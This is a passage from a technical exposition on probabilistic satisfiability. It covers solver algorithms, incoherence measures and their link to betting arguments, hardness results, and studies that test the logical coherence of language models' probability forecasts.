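Step 4 is NP-hard. If logic and probabilities are not separated, each clause has its own price, and the task is to find the world where the true clauses have the greatest total price, which is the weighted MAXSAT problem from the previous section. Finger instead writes the condition on the prices as a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver along with the certain formulas. Hansen and colleagues convert the formulas to arithmetic, so that "x or y" becomes x + y − xy with x and y equal to 0 or 1, and minimise the resulting expression. Any world that passes the test will do, so they use a fast heuristic until it fails to find one. They then need an exact search to establish that no such world remains. They found that this final search does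 not take too long, because most of the prices are zero by then.

Running time also depends on the number of rounds. Georgakopoulos and colleagues used the ellipsoid method, a linear programming algorithm that needs only a way to find a violated inequality. For m clauses, the number of rounds grows no faster than m² log m, and each round solves one MAXSAT problem. The solvers described here use the simplex method instead. Finger points out that his algorithm always terminates but has no polynomial bound on its number of steps, which could in principle be of the order of 2ᵏ.

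### How large a list can solvers handle?

*Column Generation Methods for Probabilistic Logic* (Jaumard, Hansen and Poggi de Aragão, 1991) reports solving problems with up to 140 basic claims and 300 clauses. By 1999, Hansen and colleagues reported that a Sun workstation had solved problems with up to 500 formulas, and that larger ones were possible if the solver split them into parts. *Merging the Local and Global Approaches to Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Hansen and Perron, 2004) speeds up column generation by first applying simple rules to small groups of formulas, which narrows the range of possible probabilities. Klinov and Parsia adapted the technique to a description logic, a formal language for categories and the relations between them.

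The most informative experiments are in Finger and De Bona's *Probabilistic Satisfiability: Logic-based Algorithms and Phase Transition* (2011). They generated random lists of basic claims, three-literal clauses treated as certain, and reports about single claims. Their column generation program took 0.76 seconds to find that a list with 400 claims, 400 clauses and 50 reports was coherent, and 29.4 seconds to find that one with 200 claims, 800 clauses and 100 reports was incoherent. They deliberately chose both lists from regions where the problem is easy, so these times do not show how long the program would take on hard lists of the same size.

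The random lists that are hard to check fall within a narrow range of clauses per claim. Below that range, nearly every list is coherent and the solver quickly finds a distribution, while above it nearly every list is incoherent and the solver quickly shows that no distribution exists. Within the range, the proportion of coherent lists drops sharply as the number of clauses per claim rises, and solving time peaks near the point where half the lists are coherent. Researchers call this pattern a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

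Finger and De Bona found the transition at about 4 clauses per claim for lists with 40 claims and 4 reports, and at about 3.9 for lists with 150 claims and 12 reports. For each ratio of clauses to claims, they generated 100 lists in the smaller experiment and 200 in the larger. In ordinary satisfiability with three-literal clauses, which corresponds to having no reports below 1, the transition is at about 4.3. It makes sense that adding reports lowers the ratio, since each report is one more condition a coherent list must meet.

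Running time depended heavily on the algorithm. For the smaller experiment, Finger and De Bona translated each list directly into a satisfiability problem, with logical variables for the k + 1 worlds and for every binary digit of their weights. This translation grows like k³ log k, and even lists of six reports were almost impractical to check near the transition. They also ran an older form of column generation on the same lists, in which every certain clause has its own equation. It was even slower, by a wide margin, and showed no phase transition. The peak is therefore partly a property of the solver, so an evaluator cannot conclude from slow running times that the list itself is hard.

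The same pattern appears in solvers for richer languages. Caleiro et al. (2017), in *Classical Generalized Probabilistic Satisfiability*, found it for the logic of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, which allows reports to be compared and combined. Finger, Flaminio and colleagues, in *Satisfiability for Probability Modalities*, found it for a fuzzy logic, where the statement that an event is probable can be true to a degree. No theory yet explains the peak in solving time for NP-complete problems, as Preto, Fermé and Finger (2022) point out in *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria*. The experiments also use random clauses, which have far less structure than the questions an evaluator would ask about elections or share prices. They show that lists with dozens of reports and hundreds of claims can be practical to check, but not how long a particular questionnaire would take.

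### Tree-like lists and other easy structures

Some kinds of structure guarantee a fast check. Suppose a list concerns 1,000 claims in a row, and each formula involves only a claim and the next one. The full linear program has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ unknowns, but one with 3,996 is enough. It has four unknown weights for each of the 999 pairs of neighbours, one for each combination of truth values. The four weights for a pair must add up to 1 and match the reports about that pair. Pairs that share a claim must also give it the same probability.

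Any solution extends to a distribution over all the worlds, because one can choose the truth values one after another along the row, as with the chain of three claims in the previous section. The same argument works for any tree. It also works for larger groups of claims that overlap in a tree-like way, as long as each formula only uses claims from one group. The amount of computation then depends mainly on the size of the largest group, since a group of g claims needs 2ᵍ unknowns.

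Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved their result about trees by a different method that also covers some lists with cycles. PSAT reduces to MAXSAT on the same clauses, so any structure that makes MAXSAT easy also makes PSAT easy. For clauses with at most two literals, they translated MAXSAT into the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that the lines between the groups have the greatest total weight.

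The graph has a point for each literal and one extra point, F, for "false". A very heavy line joins each claim to its negation, which forces the two into different groups. The literals in the same group as F count as false. A clause "a or b" with weight w becomes a triangle between F, a and b, with weight w/2 on each side. If a and b are both false, all three points are in the same group and the triangle contributes nothing. Otherwise, exactly two of its sides run between the groups and together contribute w. The best division of the points therefore gives the best world for MAXSAT.

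Maximum cut is NP-hard in general, but it has a polynomial-time algorithm for planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. To check whether this algorithm applies, one can leave out F and draw only the literals, with a line between each claim and its negation and between any two literals that share a clause. If this graph is outerplanar, meaning it can be drawn with no crossings and every point on the outer edge, then F can be placed outside and connected to every literal without crossing a line, so the whole graph is planar. A ring of claims with one clause for each pair of neighbours gives an outerplanar graph, however long the ring is. Lists whose claims form a tree also do, after a small adjustment.

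Georgakopoulos and colleagues' bound for outerplanar lists grows like n⁶ log n, so doubling the number of claims multiplies it by more than 64. For trees, the small linear program with four unknowns per pair is more practical.

### The incoherence distance

An exact check is too strict for rounded numbers. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must occur, and a system that considers them equally likely reports 0.33 for each. The reports add up to 0.99, so the list is incoherent, but only because of rounding.

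A better question is how far the list is from being coherent, which is what the incoherence distance measures. If pᵢ is the reported probability of formula Fᵢ, and P(Fᵢ) is its probability under a distribution P, then

distance = min over P of max over i of |P(Fᵢ) − pᵢ|.

In the example, raising each report by a third of 0.01 makes the list coherent, so the distance is about 0.0033. The linear program can compute this distance with a small change. An extra unknown, t, limits how far each probability may be from its report. Each equation P(Fᵢ) = pᵢ becomes the two inequalities P(Fᵢ) − pᵢ ≤ t and pᵢ − P(Fᵢ) ≤ t, and the program minimises t.

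Rounding to two decimals moves each reported number by at most 0.005, so a distance greater than 0.005 after rounding proves that the original numbers were incoherent. A distance within that limit doesn't settle whether they were coherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimals, which lowers the limit to 0.00005. Random variation between answers has no fixed limit, so an evaluator who wants to allow for it needs to ask the same questions several times and measure how much the answers vary.

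The distance also depends on which probabilities may change. The doctor's hypothesis consists of three formulas with probability 1. If these probabilities may change too, lowering each of them by 1/30 and raising each gene's probability by 1/30 makes the list coherent, so the distance is about 0.033. If the hypothesis is fixed, the gene probabilities must rise from 0.6 to 2/3, and the distance doubles to about 0.067. An evaluator who has supplied a logical rule, such as that a tournament has only one winner, should keep it fixed. Otherwise, the calculation treats the rule as something the system might have got slightly wrong.

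### Why the distance equals a betting profit

The distance equals the largest profit that an opponent can guarantee per unit staked, and the proof has three steps. Let bᵢ be the opponent's stake on formula Fᵢ, positive for buying tickets and negative for selling them, with the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1. The opponent's average profit under a distribution P is the sum of bᵢ(P(Fᵢ) − pᵢ) over all the reports.

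First, fix P. The opponent who wants the highest average profit puts the whole stake on the report that differs most from P, and earns exactly that difference. The distance is therefore the result of a game in which P is chosen to make the profit small, and the opponent then chooses the stakes to make it large:

distance = min over P of max over b of Σ bᵢ(P(Fᵢ) − pᵢ).

Second, the result is the same if the opponent commits to the stakes before anyone chooses P. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a form of linear programming duality.

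Third, once the stakes are fixed, the distribution that is worst for the opponent puts all its weight on a single world, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest of the values averaged. The distance therefore equals the largest profit the opponent can guarantee in every world by choosing the stakes. In the "differs" example, both are 0.9 − 2/3, or about 0.233.

For long lists, this equality gives limits on the distance before the calculation is finished. The distance is at most t if some distribution comes within t of all the reports, and at least g if some set of bets guarantees a profit of g. Each round of column generation produces both limits. The small program for the current worlds gives t, and its dual prices are a set of stakes. The search for a new world then finds the world where those stakes earn the opponent the least, and the profit there is g. The evaluator can stop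 when the two limits are close enough, or as soon as the lower one exceeds what rounding could explain.

Other measures of incoherence correspond to other betting limits. If we minimise the sum of the changes instead of the largest change, the result equals the most an opponent can be sure of winning when they can stake up to 1 on each formula separately. For the three "differs" reports, the smallest total change is 0.7, which is also the opponent's guaranteed gain from selling one ticket on each. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, showed that measures computer scientists had developed for repairing databases correspond in this way to measures philosophers had derived from Dutch books. The two groups had worked largely unaware of each other. Hansen and colleagues describe another kind of repair, which deletes as few reports as possible.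 It needs whole-number unknowns to record which reports are deleted, so it is no longer an ordinary linear program.

De Bona and Finger proved that a measure of incoherence cannot consider only the smallest groups of conflicting reports if it is zero exactly for coherent lists and changes gradually as the reports change. Their counterexample has three reports. To illustrate, suppose a system gives "A and B" a probability of 0.51, "A without B" 0.5, and A 0.8. The first two reports conflict because they add up to 1.01. This is the only minimal conflict, since the report about A is compatible with either of them separately. Lowering each of the first two by 0.005 resolves it, but the list is still incoherent because they now add up to 1 and the system gave A only 0.8.

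But the probability of A should equal the sum of the other two, and 0.8 is 0.21 below that sum. The distance for all three reports is 0.07, fourteen times the distance for the first two alone. An evaluator who examined only the minimal conflict would conclude that rounding to two decimals could explain the whole problem.

### Tolerance does not remove the hardness

Deciding whether the distance is exactly zero is the same problem as PSAT. Rounded reports require only a rough estimate of the distance, but in the worst case even that is NP-hard to compute.

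A single report is enough to show this. Suppose a system gives a long formula F a probability of 1. The distance is 0 if some world makes F true, and 1 if no world does, because every distribution then gives F a probability of 0. An algorithm that could always estimate the distance with an error of less than 1/2 would therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

Estimating the distance remains hard even if an evaluator avoids this case by asking only about short formulas, each a clause with three literals. Suppose each clause is about three different basic claims, and the system gives every clause probability 1. If some world makes all the clauses true, the distance is 0. Each clause is false for only one of the eight combinations of truth values of its claims, so the uniform distribution, which gives every world the same weight, makes it false with probability 1/8. The distance is therefore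 never more than 1/8.

The eight possible clauses about A, B and C reach this maximum. In every world, exactly one of them is false, so their probabilities of being false add up to 1, and at least one must be 1/8 or more.

In 1997, Johan Håstad proved that, for any small positive number ε, it is NP-hard to distinguish clause sets that some world makes entirely true from sets in which no world makes more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses true. In the second kind, at least a fraction 1/8 − ε of the clauses are false in every world. Under any distribution, the average probability that a clause is false is therefore at least 1/8 − ε, and at least one clause is false with at least this average probability. The distance therefore lies between 1/8 − ε and 1/8 for these sets, and is 0 for satisfiable sets.

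It is NP-hard, by Håstad's theorem, to accept every coherent list and reject every list with a distance above 0.12, even if either answer is allowed for the lists in between. This is true even though the tolerance is 24 times the largest error that rounding to two decimals can cause.

Preto and colleagues found a similar obstacle to estimating one more probability from a coherent list. They considered an observer who knows that the players of a game will reach a pure Nash equilibrium, where each player makes a definite choice and none could gain by changing only their own. The observer has assigned probabilities to some of the players' actions and wants to know the lowest probability that another action could have. They showed how to add an action to any game so that the new action's lowest possible probability is 0 if the original game has a pure equilibrium and 1 if it has none. An estimate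 with an error below 1/2 would be enough to determine whether the original game has a pure equilibrium, which is an NP-complete problem for the compactly described games they studied.

But a solver that can check whether such lists are coherent can also find these limits. To find the lowest possible value, the observer adds the condition that the unknown probability is at most 0.5 and checks whether the list is still coherent. Each check halves the range that could contain the lowest value, and the next check uses the midpoint of the remaining range. Ten checks determine the value to within 0.001.

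## Language models' forecasts put to the test

Checking the lists that researchers have put to language models takes little computation, because they are much smaller and more regular than the lists in the hardness proofs, which encode colourings and sets of clauses. Some experiments compute the incoherence distance for a complete list of answers. Others test only a few identities that every coherent list must satisfy, such as the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.

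### Fourteen questions about the next day's return

Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposed using de Finetti's theorem to evaluate language models without knowing the right answers. Andrews and Sarkar then tried this on 15 models, with questions about 100 stock-days, each a single stock on a given date in late 2025. The prompt showed the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and normally left out the company's name. The model had to state, to four decimal places, the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range.

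Three cut-off points, at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, divide the possible returns into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model received each question in a separate session, so it could not see its other answers. Across all the variants described below, the experiment collected 365,100 answers.

One particularly incoherent set of answers gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges together make up the wide one, so its probability should have been their sum, 0.7833. An opponent can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the opponent keeps 0.0111. Because the three stakes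 add up to one unit, this profit is also the incoherence distance. Raising the two narrow probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the wide one by the same amount makes the three coherent.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Betting against it yielded an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six, far more than rounding could explain. The least coherent model was Mistral Small 3.2, against which the profit averaged 0.199, almost a hundred times as much.

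Accuracy varied far less than coherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and the models' scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by coherence and by accuracy still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical order. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed in coherence by more than sampling error could explain, compared with 32 for accuracy.

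Part of this correlation is mathematically necessary. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short geometric proof, extending a 2009 theorem by Predd and others. The coherent lists of probabilities form a solid whose corners are possible worlds, like Pitowsky's correlation polytope. Moving an incoherent list to the nearest point of the solid brings it closer to every corner, including the one that represents the actual outcome. The Brier score depends on the squared distance to that corner, so the correction improves the score whatever the outcome.

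The improvement is usually small because it grows with the square of the incoherence. In the three-range example, the correction lowers the sum of the squared errors by 3 × 0.0111², or about 0.0004. For Mistral Small 3.2, which had an incoherence distance of 0.2 on 14 events, a correction would improve the Brier score by at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003. Forecasts that differ greatly in coherence can therefore differ only slightly in accuracy.

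The correlation may also be due to memorisation. Several of the models have training data from after the dates in the sample, and a model that had memorised the outcomes would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent. GPT-OSS-120B does not have this problem, because OpenAI released it before the sample begins.

### Why the check was cheap

Andrews and Sarkar built the events from the possible worlds, so they knew every world in advance. One day's return has four possible outcomes, so the linear program needs only four unknown weights to check 14 reports. Their largest version covered four consecutive days and included combinations such as "up on day one and down on day three", which gave 248 events but only 4⁴ = 256 outcomes.

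An evaluator who received the same 248 questions as unrelated sentences would have to work out which combinations of answers are possible, and in principle there could be 2²⁴⁸ of them. The check would also no longer take little compute if the design covered many more days, since each extra day multiplies the number of outcomes by four, and 15 days would give more than a billion.

### What makes the answers more or less coherent

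Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when questions linked several quantities. For example, the model answered 14 questions about each of two stocks and then 16 about both together, such as whether both would end up in their lowest ranges. The separate answers about each stock can't conflict with those about the other, because any distribution for one can be combined with any distribution for the other. Adding the joint questions raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024 on average, more than the profit in the basic experiment.

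A longer list can have a larger incoherence distance because it has more reports that might conflict. To separate this from the effect of logical links, Andrews and Sarkar compared lists of eight events each. In the linked lists, some joint events added up exactly to a single event, while in the dispersed lists they did not. The linked lists had a higher profit, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

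The prompt also affected coherence. Telling the model how often the stock's past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but telling it to count these frequencies itself and then apply judgement made them less coherent. Adding a news headline about the company also reduced coherence.

Irrelevant remarks could increase incoherence tenfold. Even a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning had a measurable effect. The largest increases came from remarks that the user felt optimistic, or knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. A gut feeling like this could cause a conflict because it appears in both the question about an event and the question about its complement. If it moved answers of 0.4 and 0.6 halfway towards 0.7, they would become 0.55 and 0.65, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

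Asking all 14 questions in a single prompt almost eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing events that were less closely connected logically made the answers less coherent. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently give coherent answers when the prompt contains all the questions, but it does not work out the related questions when given only one.

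Averaging repeated answers reduced the model's incoherence only a little. The incoherence distance of averaged answers can never exceed the average distance of the separate sets, so averaging could have helped if the answers had varied at random. But 95% of the answers were the same in all five repetitions, so an evaluator cannot dismiss this model's incoherence as noise.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, and found a profit between 0.007 and 0.008 at each horizon. All these results concern stock returns, and the experiments with prompts used only one model, so results may differ for other subjects and models.

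### Ten selected checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used questions about politics, technology and other news. They chose ten consistency rules, seven about plain probabilities and three involving conditional probabilities, and built small groups of questions to test each one. The questions came from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles. Most forecasters, each a language model with a particular style of prompt, answered 500 groups for each rule.

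To score a violation, Paleka and colleagues imagine that the forecaster runs a market whose prices an opponent can change. Moving the price of an event from p to q earns the opponent log(q/p) if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not. If the forecaster gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the opponent moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns about 0.01 whether the claim is true or false. A profit of 0.01 or more counts as a violation.

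Unlike the incoherence distance, the market score gives extra weight to errors near 0 and 1. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.89 and its negation 0.01, the sum is also off by 0.1, so the incoherence distance is 0.05 for both pairs. The market score is about 0.057 for the second pair, more than five times the score for the first. The extra weight makes sense if the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

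A second score allows for random error by comparing the answers with those of an imaginary forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurred. A deviation counts as a violation if it is larger than 99% of such forecasts would show.

The table gives the market-score results for the seven rules about plain probabilities. The violation columns describe o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The correlations are across forecasters, and a positive value means that less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores.

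| Rule | Violations, platform questions | Violations, news questions | Correlation, platform | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a claim have the same probability | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
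| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B without A) | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |

Rules that require an exact equality failed more often than most rules that only set limits. One of the rules about conditional probabilities had the strongest correlation with accuracy, 0.92 on the platform questions. Over all ten rules, the market score correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions.

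These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so consistency predicted accuracy only slightly better than a test unrelated to forecasting. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than answering 50% to everything, to avoid making the correlation look too strong. The relationship can also be unstable, as with the negation rule, whose correlation is 0.60 for one set of questions and −0.36 for the other.

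### A model that answers only with probabilities

TypeSafe's Jev is a typed-decision model, which returns a probability or a distribution over listed options instead of text. Software can act directly on its answers, for example by sending a customer to the billing department if the probability of a refund request is above a threshold. The action may depend on whether the programmer phrased the question positively or negatively.

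Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev in *Beyond Calibration* on 160 items, each with three possible labels. Some items asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the rest asked what medical abstracts supported. Jev answered ten questions about each item. For each label X, three questions asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. The tenth asked which label applied.

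The sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated answers would produce. Li and colleagues put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. The average difference was 0.122 when the model wrote out a probability and 0.293 when they read the probability from its first output token. With the first-token method, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

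Part of Qwen's incoherence therefore comes from how it was measured. The written probabilities for a claim and its negation usually added up to more than 1, while the first-token probabilities usually added up to less than 1. Results also differ between models. Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly.

Jev did noticeably worse when all three labels were involved. Its separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Because exactly one label applies, the three probabilities must average 1/3. Jev's averaged 0.380, while its answers to the "not X" questions averaged close to the required 2/3. Li and colleagues could therefore trace most of the problem to the questions about single labels without knowing any correct answers.

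Unlike GPT-OSS-120B, Jev did not become more coherent when it received all the questions for an item at once. Its average miss on the negation pairs stayed at 0.064.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, asks when incoherence proves that a model is badly calibrated. Suppose a model's answers to "A?" and "not A?" both average 0.8. The true frequencies must add up to 1, so the average error over the two questions is at least 0.3, whichever events occur. But the answers don't show which question the error comes from. Kato tested four models, including Jev, on two data sets. In all seven combinations of model and data set that passed a pilot test, the lower limit on the calibration error was positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194.

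A model's probabilities can be incoherent even when its answers to each kind of question are well calibrated. In one of Kato's examples, a model always answers "A?" correctly, with 0 or 1, and always answers "not A?" with 0.5. If A is true half the time, both kinds of answer are perfectly calibrated, although every pair is incoherent.

### What selected checks leave undetected

Jev's results show how a list of probabilities can pass one check and fail another. For example, if a model gives each of three mutually exclusive labels a probability of 0.38 and each negation 0.62, each label's probability and its negation's add up to 1, but the three labels' probabilities add up to 1.14, so no distribution can match them.

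A rule can also miss a conflict among the claims it mentions. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B, 0.6 to "A and B", and 0.4 to "A or B". These numbers satisfy P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B), since both sides equal 1, but "A and B" cannot be more probable than A. The linear program would find this conflict because it checks everything that follows from the four probabilities, not just one equation.

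Adding more rules catches more conflicts, but checks on groups of any fixed size still miss some, as the lists of single claims and pairs showed. Dragonevskiy considers an opponent who may bet on at most k claims at a time, chosen to match a rule of logic. The opponent becomes stronger as k grows. For any fixed k, checking all such bets takes polynomial time, whereas the full check is NP-complete. A single violation proves incoherence, but passing selected checks proves only that the answers are free of the kinds of conflict those checks look for.

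Some uninformative answers pass even a long series of checks. Always answering 50% satisfies the negation and paraphrase rules. A model that gave 1/3 to every single-label question in Li and colleagues' test and 2/3 to every complement would pass all their checks, and would also pass a complete check, because these answers match the uniform distribution over the three labels.

### Turning ordinary claims into formulas

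Every check assumes that someone has already worked out how the claims are logically related, which is often the least certain step. For example, "the law will pass before 2028" and "the law will not pass before 2027" are both true if the law passes during 2027. A forecaster who gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 is coherent and thinks there is a 20% chance of the law passing that year. An evaluator who mistook the claims for opposites would wrongly report a violation.

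Andrews and Sarkar avoided this problem by defining the events numerically. Li and colleagues stated in every question that exactly one of the three labels applied, so the relations followed from the text. Relations fixed this way are as reliable as the evaluator's logic, but the method only works for questions the evaluator designs.

Paleka and colleagues relied on language models for questions from the news. GPT-4o wrote the negations, paraphrases and combinations, including the detailed conditions for deciding each question. Another language model call rejected groups that lacked the intended structure, such as pairs in which the second question's conditions were not the opposite of the first's. In their tests, fewer than 5% of the outcomes they assigned to the news questions were wrong, but this figure covers errors about whether events happened, not errors in the logical relations. If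 as many as 5% of the negation pairs were faulty and every faulty pair appeared as a violation, o1-mini's violation rate on platform questions would still be at least 53%. Such errors would matter much more for a model that rarely violates the rules.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) uses a language model to find relations between existing questions on prediction markets. The model is prompted to assume that one statement is true and judge whether each of the others can still be true. Within a single market, such as one on whether team A wins, team B wins or the match is a tie, only one outcome can occur. The correct answers are therefore known, so the model can be tested on single markets before it is relied on for questions from different markets.

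A mistaken relation can produce false alarms, as in the example of the law, or hide real conflicts if it leaves out a connection. Kato points out that these errors are not equally harmful. Weakening a relation allows more worlds, which can only make the list easier to match. An evaluator who is unsure whether two claims exclude each other should therefore leave the rule out. The check may then miss a conflict, but the omission won't cause a false alarm.

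Ordinary "if" sentences are especially hard to translate into propositional logic. Suppose a system gives 0.1 to rain tomorrow and 0.2 to "if it rains tomorrow, the match will be cancelled". In propositional logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so this one must have a probability of at least 0.9. But most people would read it as a claim about what happens given rain, which makes 0.2 reasonable. Dragonevskiy measured a median incoherence between 0.35 and 0.50 for "if" sentences in four small models, but at most 0.024 for the main types of question combined. Dragonevskiy had expected this difficulty and kept the "if" sentences out of the main result.

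Relations that come from a data set can also be misleading. Matta and colleagues compared two-step questions with simplified versions that supply the answer to the first step. They measured a model's confidence by asking each question 16 times and counting how often the same answer came back. They reasoned that a model should never be more confident about the full question, but on 31% of the questions it was. However, a coherent model can behave this way if it gets the first step wrong. Suppose it wrongly believes that a famous director made a certain film. It may be very confident when asked who the film's director is married to, and much less confident once the question names the real, obscure director. The simplified question is easier only for a model that already had the first step right, so some of the 31% may reflect factual mistakes instead of incoherence.

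When the model in the same experiment stated its confidence as a number, the violation rate fell to 4.9%. The rate fell because nearly all the stated numbers were close to 1, which left little room for one to exceed another, and not because the model reasoned better.

### Correcting answers and training models

An evaluator can remove incoherence after a model has answered. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and replaces its original answer with the probability that an opponent betting against it would have chosen. Correcting answers for one coherence rule made them more consistent with that rule, but did not reliably make them more consistent with the other rules or more accurate.

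Dragonevskiy got similarly mixed results from moving a small model's answers to the nearest coherent ones. The share of correct answers rose from 53% to 61% for negation pairs but fell from 50% to 47% for questions asked in two formats. These results are consistent with the theorem about Brier scores, which guarantees a smaller squared error but not more answers on the correct side of 0.5.

Training a model to forecast can improve its coherence even when the training doesn't target coherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train OpenForecaster-8B from Qwen3-8B and compared the two on Paleka and colleagues' checks. The average market score, where lower is better, fell by 15%. It improved most on "and" questions, from 0.016 to 0.004, but the trained model did worse on negation. On the score that allows for random error, the overall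 improvement was only 4%.

Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary language-model training can itself cause incoherence. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts text perfectly will learn that a question's style is evidence about who wrote it. It might therefore give the claim a probability of 0.6 when the question is in one style and 0.4 when it is in the other. An opponent who trades on both answers gains 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not remove the difference, because training only rewards predicting the text and never compares the two answers.

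To reduce incoherence, Dragonevskiy adds the opponent's guaranteed profit to the training loss. The opponent bets on claims and their negations, and on the same claim in two question formats. In a first experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this nearly eliminated incoherence between claims and their negations, but two of the four training runs made the model worse at telling true claims from false ones. The model could avoid the penalty by answering 0.5 to everything, or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

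A second experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims with known answers. Over ten runs, the typical incoherence on negation was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for a model trained only on the task. The average profit from differences between formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041. Accuracy on new factual questions was 85%, slightly above the comparison model's 83%. Two of the ten runs still failed the stability test, one of them narrowly.

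The accuracy penalty alone reduced the incoherence on negation to 0.118, so the opponent was not responsible for all of the improvement. But the penalty did not reduce differences between formats, where the profit was 0.137. The opponent seems to be needed to make a model answer consistently when the wording changes.

In these experiments, the opponent was given the relations between claims. Dragonevskiy also trained an opponent that had to pick out the real relations from a list of four real and four false ones. Betting on the false ones could never guarantee a profit. The opponent learned to place about 75% of its stakes on the real relations, and the model it trained became about as coherent as before. This is encouraging for open-ended text, where nobody supplies the relations, but this opponent only had to choose from a short list.

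The method was less reliable with a 7-billion-parameter model. Incoherence on negation fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of the four runs left the model answering factual questions at close to chance. Dragonevskiy suggests that the training settings need adjusting for each model size.

Even before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model looked almost perfectly coherent within a single question format. Most of its answers were close to 0 or 1, including answers about invented people and objects, for which it had no evidence. SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family, was less coherent by the same measure, but its answers were confident mainly for real facts and uncertain for invented ones.

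## Lists with conditional probabilities and independence claims

The probability of "if it rains tomorrow, the match will be cancelled", in the everyday sense of "if", is a conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B).

The division seems to rule out a linear program, since P(A and B) and P(B) are both sums of unknown weights. But the report supplies the value of the quotient. If P(A | B) = 0.3, multiplying both sides by P(B) gives

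P(A and B) − 0.3 × P(B) = 0,

which is linear. In the matrix of the linear program, the row for this report has 0.7 in the worlds where A and B are both true, −0.3 where only B is true, and 0 where B is false.

Suppose a system gives rain (B) a probability of 0.5, cancellation (A) 0.7, and cancellation given rain 0.3.

| Report | Both true | Only A | Only B | Neither | Required total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
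| (all worlds) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A: 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| A given B: 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight the reports require | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.05 | |

The list is incoherent because one weight is negative. Even if the match were cancelled in every dry case, the probability of cancellation would be only 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65.

A coherent list of k reports still needs at most k + 1 worlds, because the argument for that bound does not depend on the entries being 0 or 1. The problem therefore stays in NP. Georgakopoulos and colleagues noted that their colouring proof also establishes NP-completeness for lists that give the probabilities of some basic claims together with some conditional probabilities. Their translation gives u₁ probability 1/3, and whenever u₁ has positive probability, the report that "not u₁ or not u₂" has probability 1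 is equivalent to P(u₂ | u₁) = 0.

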